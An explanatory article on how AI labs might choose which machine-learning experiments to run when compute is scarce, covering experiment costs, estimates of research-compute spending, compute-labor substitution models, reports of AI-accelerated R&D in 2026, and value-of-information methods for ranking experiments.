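# Choosing informative experiments when compute, not researcher labor, is scarce

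## What a machine-learning experiment costs and what it is for

In a machine-learning experiment, a researcher changes a model's structure, training data or training procedure, trains the model with that change, and compares it with a model that lacks it. Laboratories that build large AI systems run such experiments all the time, because theory seldom predicts which changes will help.

Every experiment uses labor and compute. Labor is the work of thinking up a change to test, writing the code and interpreting the result, and AI systems now do a growing share of it. Compute is time on the specialized processors that train and run models. AI systems can propose and code experiments much faster than a laboratory can run them, so it matters which ones the laboratory chooses. Researchers disagree about how far compute, rather than labor, limits progress. Either way, an uninformative run uses as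 much compute as an informative one.

### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team trains language models, which predict the next piece of a text from what came before. What a model learns is stored in its parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that turn the text so far into a prediction. Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, called the training loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that loss. It repeats this for many thousands of batches. The rule that sets the direction and size of each adjustment is the optimizer. Someone on the team has read about a new optimizer and thinks it would reduce the loss faster than the one they use.

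Proposing an experiment takes a little labor and no compute. A careful proposal takes slightly more labor because the team has to decide in advance what to measure and how large an improvement would justify a switch.

Writing the code also takes labor, plus a few minutes of compute for trial runs that catch crashes. When an AI agent writes the code, that labor uses compute as well. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes public accounts of how AI companies use their compute. It counts coding agents under "internal inference", where inference means running a trained model rather than training one.

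Next comes the training run, where most of the compute goes. Laboratories count it in GPU-hours: one hour on one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training. To turn the size of a run into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study from the research organization Epoch AI, use this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

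FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of the calculation, and the fraction gives the number of GPU-hours. Utilization is the share of the chip's peak speed that a run reaches. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for ordinary language-model training, on a chip that peaks at 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

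Suppose the team tests its optimizer on a small model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in total. At 25% utilization, that takes about 135 GPU-hours, which cost about $270 at $2 an hour.

The team can't judge the new optimizer from one run alone, because it also needs a run with the old optimizer for comparison. Each run starts from random parameters and reads its text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed will end at slightly different losses, so a small gap between the optimizers could be luck. Researchers usually repeat each run with several seeds to account for this.

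Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training and that training does not change. The best known is the learning rate, which scales each update to the model's weights. A new optimizer may work best at a different learning rate from the old one, so testing it only at the old one's best rate would be unfair. Trying five learning rates with three seeds each, for both optimizers, takes 30 runs.

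| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on one server with eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New optimizer only | 1 | 135 | $270 | 17 hours |
| New and old optimizer | 2 | 270 | $540 | 34 hours |
| Both, three seeds each | 6 | 810 | $1,620 | 4 days |
| Both, three seeds, five learning rates | 30 | 4,050 | $8,100 | 3 weeks |
| One run with ten times the parameters and ten times the text | 1 | 13,500 | $27,000 | 10 weeks |

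Teams prefer to test ideas on small models because a single run at the larger size uses more than three times as much compute as the whole 30-run comparison at the smaller one (bottom row).

The time column depends on how much hardware the team has. With 30 servers instead of one, all 30 runs would finish in 17 hours, using the same 4,050 GPU-hours at the same cost. This is parallel compute, which means using more hardware to run many experiments at once. Serial compute, which means running experiments one after another on the same hardware, is slower but lets the team look at early results before paying for later runs.

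After training, the team measures each model's loss on text kept out of the training data, and perhaps its score on some coding or reasoning problems. This usually takes far less compute than training, although tests in which a model works through long tasks can take a lot. Interpreting the results takes labor, and it can be the hardest part. Suppose the new optimizer does better at four of five learning rates, but at the fifth, the loss in one of its runs shoots up and never recovers. The team has to decide whether this is a bug, bad luck, or a sign of what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

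Finally, the team decides whether to drop the optimizer, test it on a bigger model, or use it in the final training run, which produces a released model. Nobody will ever use the 30 small models. The $8,100 paid only for a better-informed choice, so it was wasted if the team would have adopted the optimizer whatever the results were.

### Taste

The 30-run design is also wasteful. The team could first try all five learning rates with one seed for each optimizer, which takes ten runs, and then add two more seeds only at each optimizer's best rate, which takes four. These 14 runs would use 1,890 GPU-hours, less than half of what the 30-run design uses. However, the last four runs cannot start until the first ten finish, and a learning rate may look best in the first round because of a lucky seed.

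Choices like this draw on what researchers call research taste, which is skill at picking problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Experimental taste is the part that covers designing experiments and interpreting results once the problem is fixed. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts, measures only experimental taste. Its tasks run on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and it compares the models with the experts at a budget of 40 GPU-hours, or about $80 at the price above. It also separates research decisions from coding, so that programming skill is not mistaken for judgment.

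*TastyBench*, another attempt to measure taste in language models, calls much the same skill "tactical taste" and describes research taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency. Someone who picks the right experiment learns more from fewer GPU-hours. In the optimizer example, a few minutes' thought produced a redesign that gets roughly the same answer with less than half the compute.

### Where laboratories' compute goes

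An experiment that costs a few thousand dollars is a minor expense for a large laboratory, but the total cost of its experiments is not. Research compute is processor time spent on experiments and development rather than on serving users. Companies don't usually disclose how much of it goes to experiments, but an outsider can estimate an upper limit by subtracting the estimated cost of the final training runs from a company's total spending on research compute.

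Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on training and research compute in 2024. Press reports put the company's costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that "multiple" meant two, so it counted $2 billion of actual research spending that year. It combined this with the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research.

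Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final training runs model by model. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the probable size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price of a chip ($1.50 to $3). For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into dollars. The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the spending on research compute.

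The estimate of one tenth is uncertain. Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges for GPT-4.5 gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, which alone would be nearly a quarter of the $5 billion. If the guess about the two years is wrong and OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research compute in 2024, the share rises to about 12%. The spending figures also come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. But none of these uncertainties comes close to making final training runs the larger part of the spending.

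A result from one company in one year could be a fluke, so Denain and Wu also checked two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because companies pay for development before release. They estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula above, drawing the uncertain inputs at random 50,000 times to see how much the estimate varied.

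| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

As Denain and Wu point out, three companies with such wide error bars can't settle whether a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments of its own because it can copy what already works elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the experiments behind Hailuo stay in the total.

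The other 80 or 90 percent paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending, and the final training runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy fewer operations. Experiments crash, wait in queues and leave chips idle while someone looks for a bug, whereas engineers work hard to keep every chip busy during a final training run.

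OpenAI's spending on cloud compute has since grown from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits the 2025 figure about evenly between research and inference, which would put research compute at about $8 billion. It may have been higher, since TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending that year went to Microsoft, one of its main cloud suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. None of these newer totals separates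 final training runs from experiments, so that split still has to be estimated from the older shares.

These companies also spend more on compute than on people, at least where the accounts allow a comparison. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. The comparison will get harder as AI systems take over more of the labor, because they use the same pool of processors as the experiments. Anthropic has begun to track how it allocates compute, one of three measures it shares in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help the public follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 20, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's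 research compute, and safety work about 6%.

### Many candidates, one budget

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and a million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. Compute can still look scarce from inside a research team. Suppose the team with the new optimizer gets 5,000 GPU-hours a week, which is about 30 GPUs running around the clock, and has 50 ideas to test. A fair test of each idea takes the six-run comparison from the table, which uses 810 GPU-hours, so the team can test six ideas this week. A coding agent could add another 50 ideas by tomorrow morning, with working code for each.

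The team's fixed budget covers only a few experiments, and each result will change what is worth trying next, so the team has to keep revising its ranking of the 50 ideas. If the first six tests show that the choice of optimizer hardly matters once the learning rate is right, a dozen other optimizer ideas become much less worth testing, and a question about learning rates that nobody had thought to ask moves to the top of the list.

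## Working out whether compute or labor limits progress

The general argument is that if AI keeps making ideas and code easier to produce while experiments need as many GPU-hours as before, choosing which experiments to run becomes the most important decision. The team that can test only six of its 50 ideas this week is an example.

Labor can sometimes replace compute, contrary to the argument's assumption. When the team cut its optimizer test from 30 runs to 14, it saved 2,160 GPU-hours with a few minutes of thought. But the test still needs at least two runs, one per optimizer, unless someone can predict the result without training anything. So the argument depends on how much compute labor can save in this way.

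### A formula for trading labor against compute

Economists describe such trades with a production function, which gives the output that each combination of inputs produces. A common one is:

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here Y is the pace of research progress, K is research compute, and L is cognitive labor from people and AI systems together. All three are multiples of today's level, so Y is 1 when K and L are 1. α is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits Y however much the other grows. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>.

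Suppose α is 0.5, compute stays fixed, and labor grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. More labor shrinks the second term in the denominator toward zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so Y stays below 2.

| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor | Labor × 10, and each GPU-hour teaches twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 3.3 |
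| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling | 5.2 |

The last column shows the effect of choosing better experiments. Learning twice as much from each GPU-hour has the same effect in the formula as doubling K. At σ = 0.5, this raises the ceiling on progress from 2 to 4, and progress at tenfold labor from 1.8 to 3.3. Increasing labor from tenfold to a hundredfold, without choosing better experiments, would raise progress from 1.8 to less than 2.

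But abundant labor makes choosing experiments well more valuable only if σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, learning twice as much per GPU-hour speeds up progress by 33% with today's labor and by 83% with ten times as much. At σ = 2, the same increase in labor shrinks the gain from 46% to 21%, because a team with that much labor has other ways to make progress.

Choosing experiments is itself labor, so if ten times as much thinking keeps producing better choices, labor is substituting for compute, and an economist would estimate a high σ from the company's books. Compute's ceiling on progress holds only if more hours of work alone don't produce better judgment about experiments.

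### What AI companies have bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from GPU rental rates.

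They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff that will get its research done. With H for human labor, w for the wage and r for the price of compute, the production function then implies:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. A company would double its compute per researcher if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, were 1, and would leave it unchanged if σ were 0. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the company would buy about six times as much compute per researcher, so compute and labor would be strong substitutes.

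This counts an arithmetic operation as equally useful in 2014 and 2024, although the best models became far larger in between, and an experiment meant to inform a bigger model may have to be bigger too. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which K was the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

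Both answers come from the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on compute rather than staff. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to wages, so if compute is measured in operations, companies shifted their spending toward the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so by that measure companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no substitute.

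The data are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor for every company and year, σ stays the same, because the error changes only the constant. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data.

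Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They note that the simpler one has better data, but also that if it were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. The estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. With only 27 observations, this is a weak reason to lean toward complements.

How much compute limits progress depends heavily on whether small runs predict large ones. If a team can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this but hold it constant. AI systems that got better at extrapolating would raise it, letting researchers learn more from the same compute, as better choices of experiment would.

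### Asking researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times the labor. The company would have enough extra processors to run the copies, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

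Most of the five researchers said the running time of experiments would be the main limit on progress. One said this was already happening, because there was a backlog of experiments. They thought progress might go 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. With α = 0.5 and 900 times the labor, the formula gives a twofold speed-up at σ = 0.5, a twentyfold one at about 0.93, and a thirtyfold one at 1. By that rough translation, the researchers were thinking of compute and labor as complements. They may also have been allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, in which case σ could be higher.

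They disagreed much more about how far better choices could stretch the compute:

| Researcher | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better priorities between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 or 5 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 1.5 | Less than fixing every bug (1.5 to 2 times as fast) | More than fixing every bug | About the same as fixing every bug |
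| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 2 to 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 10 to 100 times as fast |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 or 4 | 2 to 5 times as fast | "Massively" faster | Hardly matters |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 or 2 | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster | 5% faster |

Better design and smaller experiments speed up only the experimental part of a project, so adding their gains together doesn't give the overall speed-up. Researcher 5 expected a very large overall speed-up but expected hardly any of it to come from better experiments.

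One interviewee who expected small gains said that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest. If so, a company that could recognize those few in advance would gain a great deal. Both views could be right, because the most valuable experiments may be impossible to identify beforehand.

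The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, and Forethought thinks these people expect faster progress than most of the field does. They were also guessing about a world with abundant AI labor before anyone had seen much of it.

### Measuring the response instead

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, decline to pick a production function, arguing that nobody understands well enough how AI and human researchers differ. Their analysis needs only an elasticity, the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when AI capabilities rise by 1%.

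In their model, experimental compute becomes a bottleneck if it is a strong complement to AI capabilities, because the elasticity then falls as capabilities grow. By the formula above, at σ = 0.5, 1% more labor adds 0.5% to the pace of progress today, but only 0.09% after labor has grown tenfold. AI could therefore speed up a laboratory's research a lot at first and very little later.

To find out whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on experimental compute, by area and over time. They also ask for figures on the inference compute used for research, on which they found no public data.

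### What happened in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to such a measurement so far. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

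*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. If compute were already a tight limit, METR should have seen signs of it. But outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

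Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labor the doubling in the overall pace of AI progress would take. More capable models come from both better algorithms and more training compute, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast as before for AI to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If these have equal weights and σ = 1, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

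These numbers fit σ = 1, which Cotra assumed, but they don't rule out a ceiling. At σ = 1, twelve times the labor makes algorithms improve 3.5 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, they improve 1.85 times as fast, which is just below Cotra's range and well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Another tenfold increase in labor would separate the two cases, because the speedup would rise to 11 at σ = 1 but only to 1.98 at σ = 0.5. So a company could be close to a ceiling without having seen much sign of it.

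Anthropic's research compute may also have grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives, since the company's research compute isn't public. If the inference is right, METR found no bottleneck partly because Anthropic kept buying more compute.

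OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents worked fewer total hours than people in the company's research organization until June 2026. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Also in August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its compute also grew a lot over the same period, so the increase in experiments doesn't rule out compute as a hard limit. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

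The agents are expensive to run. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At $2 per GPU-hour, $600 would more than cover two of the small training runs in the optimizer test.

### Taking compute from users

One objection is that a large AI company already uses many of its processors to serve customers. If experiments are so valuable, it can move some of those processors to research.

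A company can run more experiments this year by taking chips from its users, but it will then be able to afford fewer chips next year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so turning away every user would about double its research compute, and it could do this only once. At σ = 0.5 and with ten times the labor, this would help as much as learning twice as much from each GPU-hour. It would also end the revenue that pays for new chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in one version of their model, where better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute for experiments.

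Compute can move quickly within research, as it did at OpenAI in August. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computing environments. In the following week, GPU time for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed. GPU time for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other runs they wanted to do, and did them as soon as processors became free. OpenAI doesn't report how useful those runs were.

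So a company as a whole can run more experiments by moving chips from other uses, such as serving users. It still has to choose its experiments carefully, because each extra one has to be worth more than whatever else the chips could do. A single team usually can't take chips from users and has to work within its allocation.

### Signs to look for

A team can find out what is limiting its progress this month without knowing σ, by recording four dates for each idea: when someone proposed it, when the code worked, when the run started, and when the team decided what to do with the result. A long wait between working code and the start of the run suggests a shortage of compute, while a long wait before the code works or after the run finishes suggests a shortage of labor.

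| Sign | If compute is the limit | If labor is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Queue of experiments with working code | Grows from week to week | Short, often empty |
| GPUs | Busy day and night | Idle while people write code or look for bugs |
| Oldest untested ideas | Have working code | Have no code yet |
| Finished runs | Somebody reads the results promptly | Results sit unread |
| A sudden gift of extra GPUs | The team fills them within days, with runs it already wanted | The team needs weeks to find a use for them |

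Idle GPUs can be misleading when the queue is long. If a fifth of them are idle while experiments wait, the cause may be the scheduling software or a team that has reserved GPUs it isn't using. Buying more GPUs would be an expensive way to fix either problem.

The resource that limits progress can also change. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over that work, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers who once lost days to a broken experiment now have more experiments ready to run and may have to wait for GPUs instead.

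Queue length is the easiest sign of a compute shortage to measure, but AI agents have made it much less reliable. At six tests a week, 50 ideas take about eight weeks to test. If the coding agent adds 50 more every day, the queue will be years long by the end of the month, even if none of the new ideas is any good. The team learns more by looking at its seventh-best idea, the first to miss this week's cut. If the team would gladly pay the roughly $1,620 needed to test it, the team is short of compute. If nobody much minds leaving it untested, the team needs better ideas, and more GPUs won't help.

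## Estimating what an experiment is worth before running it

To decide whether its seventh-best idea deserves a $1,620 test, the team has to compare that cost with the value of information, which is how much it can expect the result to improve a later decision, in the units of that decision's payoff. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer defined this value in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) as the increase in expected utility from knowing the result before choosing. Ronald Howard, whom *The Value of Information in War* credits with inventing information value theory in 1966, used the buying price, the most anyone should pay for the result. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the two measures always rank results the same way across different decisions only if the decision maker is risk neutral, meaning they care about the average payoff and not its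 spread. A team that makes dozens of small bets a year is roughly risk neutral.

### A change that probably won't help

Suppose the team is considering a change to its training procedure and gives it a 30% chance of helping. If the change helps, adopting it saves 1,000 units of compute over the next year, where one unit is 100 GPU-hours. If it doesn't, adopting it wastes 600 units on worse runs and rework. Keeping the current procedure neither saves nor wastes compute.

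With no further evidence, adopting the change has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 600 = −120, so the team leaves it alone and gets 0. If an experiment could reveal the truth with certainty, the team would adopt the change in the 30% of cases where it helps and gain 1,000 each time, which averages 300. This is the expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

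Here θ is the truth, a is the action, and U is the payoff. No real experiment can be worth more than a perfect one, so the team knows before designing anything that a test of this change is worth running only if it takes less than 300 units. When a decision depends on several unknowns, analysts also calculate this upper limit for one unknown at a time. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this the expected value of partial perfect information.

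Real tests make mistakes. The expected value of sample information allows for them by averaging over the results x that a test might give:

$$\text{EVSI} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid x]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, whether or not the change helps. The change helps and passes in 24% of cases (0.3 × 0.8), and it doesn't help but passes anyway in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). If the team adopts whatever passes, its expected gain is 0.24 × 1,000 − 0.14 × 600 = 156 units. For a test with accuracy a, the expected gain is 720a − 420, or zero where that is negative.

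| Accuracy of the test | Chance that the change helps, after a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 34% | 0 |
| 65% | 44% | 48 |
| 80% | 63% | 156 |
| 100% | 100% | 300 |

The 55% test is worthless because its result would not change the team's decision. Adopting the change is worthwhile only if the chance that it helps is above 37.5%, the point where the expected gain equals the expected loss. A pass raises that chance from 30% to only 34%, so the team would leave the change alone whether the test passed or failed. The test would still look slightly useful if it were judged by expected information gain, measured in bits.

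Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz noticed in 1984 that a small first amount of information can be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that this depends on how one measures the amount of information, and proposes a measure under which even small amounts have value. The problem remains for a team that uses GPU-hours to make its tests more accurate. For this change, any test that is right less than 58% of the time wastes compute.

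Even if the change passes the 65% test, it probably won't help. The team should still adopt it, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

Researchers can also measure an experiment's value afterward if they can find out what every option would have led to. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated financial market on the verge of a crash. An AI agent had to choose between forcing indebted traders to sell early and posting a standing offer to buy. The simulator then ran both choices to show exactly how much the agent had lost by choosing the worse one. Across 24 markets, the average loss fell from 8.9 to 3.8 when the agent could first experiment on a copy of the market. The interval around that improvement of 5.1 is wide (1.0 to 9.5), and it doesn't account for the resources the experiments used. A more realistic copy, in which traders changed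 their strategies over time, brought no clear further improvement.

### Value per unit of compute

Suppose the 80% test uses 50 units of compute, the team's whole budget for a week, and the 65% test uses 10. For a single candidate, the 80% test is the better choice, with a net value of 156 − 50 = 106, compared with 48 − 10 = 38 for the 65% test.

But the team has 50 ideas. If five of them are like this one, succeed or fail independently, and have gains that add up, the team can spend the same 50 units on five crude tests. These are worth 5 × 48 = 240, or 190 after subtracting the 50 units spent. Even with only three such ideas, the crude tests have the higher net value, 114 compared with 106.

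The general rule comes from a swapping argument. Let experiment i have value v<sub>i</sub> and cost c<sub>i</sub>, and suppose a plan includes experiment i but leaves out experiment j, where j has more value per unit of compute. Moving one unit of compute from i to j changes the plan's total value by

$$\frac{v_j}{c_j} - \frac{v_i}{c_i} > 0$$

so the plan wasn't the best one. The team should therefore sort its experiments by value per unit of compute and work down the list until the budget runs out. The crude test yields 4.8 per unit and the accurate one 3.1.

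Net value gave the opposite ranking on one candidate because it counts each unit of compute as one unit of value. When a team has a queue, using a unit of compute means giving up the value it would have produced in the best experiment that wasn't selected. If more crude tests are waiting, that value is 4.8, and subtracting it for each unit of compute gives the accurate test a net value of −84 units.

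Netflix has a similar problem with users instead of GPU-hours, because each user can be in only one test at a time. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) defines f(n) as the expected return from testing a typical idea on n users. When true effects follow a bell curve, f(n) rises faster and faster at first and then levels off. With plenty of ideas, the best test size is the n that maximizes f(n)/n, the return per user. With few ideas, the company should divide all its users equally among them, which makes each test larger.

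In one Netflix program with 250 million users, the best plan had several orders of magnitude more tests than the company was running. It also used a much weaker standard of evidence for adopting ideas, a p-value threshold nearer 0.5 than the usual 0.05, for the same reason that the team should adopt a change with a 44% chance of helping. These figures assume that tests and adoption are free. With a fixed cost per test, the best number of tests was still at least several times the current number. The effort of adoption matters more, because the usual threshold would be right if putting an idea into the product took several engineers about a year.

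### Where the ranking goes wrong

The team usually learns nothing from half a training run, so it can't always move compute one unit at a time. Suppose the only experiments available this week are the accurate test on one idea and the crude test on another. Ranking by value per unit puts the crude test first, which leaves 40 units, too few for the accurate test. The team gets a value of 48 when it could have had 156. It can easily guard against this by comparing the ranked plan with the single most valuable experiment that fits the budget and choosing the better of the two, which always gives at least half of the best possible total.

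The values of separate experiments also can't always be summed. If the team runs both tests on the same candidate and they err independently, the pair is worth 156, not 204. A change that passes the accurate test but fails the crude one still has a 48% chance of helping, so the team adopts it. A change that fails the accurate test has less than a 37.5% chance of helping, whatever the crude test shows. The crude test therefore adds no value to the accurate one, because its result can't change the decision.

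The five crude tests are worth much less if the team can adopt only one of the five changes, for example because all of them replace the same component. There is a 94% chance that at least one change passes, and a change that has passed is worth 109 on average, so the five tests together are worth 103. The accurate test on a single candidate is then the better use of the week.

When only the best candidate counts, the economist Martin Weitzman's solution to the "Pandora's Box" problem ranks experiments differently from value per unit of compute. Suppose each experiment reveals a candidate's value exactly, and compute is measured in the same units as value. Each candidate's g is the fallback value at which the expected improvement from testing it equals the compute the test uses. A candidate with a 30% chance of being worth 1,000 that takes 60 to test has g = 800, because 0.3 × (1,000 − 800)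 = 60. One with a 90% chance of being worth 300 that takes 27 to test has g = 270. The team tests candidates in descending order of g and stops once its best result is at least as good as every remaining g. Value per unit of compute would put the safer candidate first, but testing the riskier one first is better by 8 units on average, because if it succeeds, the team doesn't need to test the other.

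The loss can be much larger than that. In *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) point to problems where choosing by expected improvement per unit of cost does arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it keeps selecting low-cost experiments of little value. They add that the rule works well on many practical problems. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) divides by a power of the cost instead, and a power below 1 would penalize high-cost runs less.

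An experiment's value also depends on when its result arrives. If the team settles the design of its final training run in two weeks, a result that arrives in three is worth nothing to that decision, however few GPU-hours it takes. Even without a deadline, the team loses savings while it waits. If a change would save 1,000 units a year, each week of delay loses about 19. Health economists also account for this loss. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of whether a further clinical trial would be worthwhile, counts the delay in making recommendations as a cost of the research.

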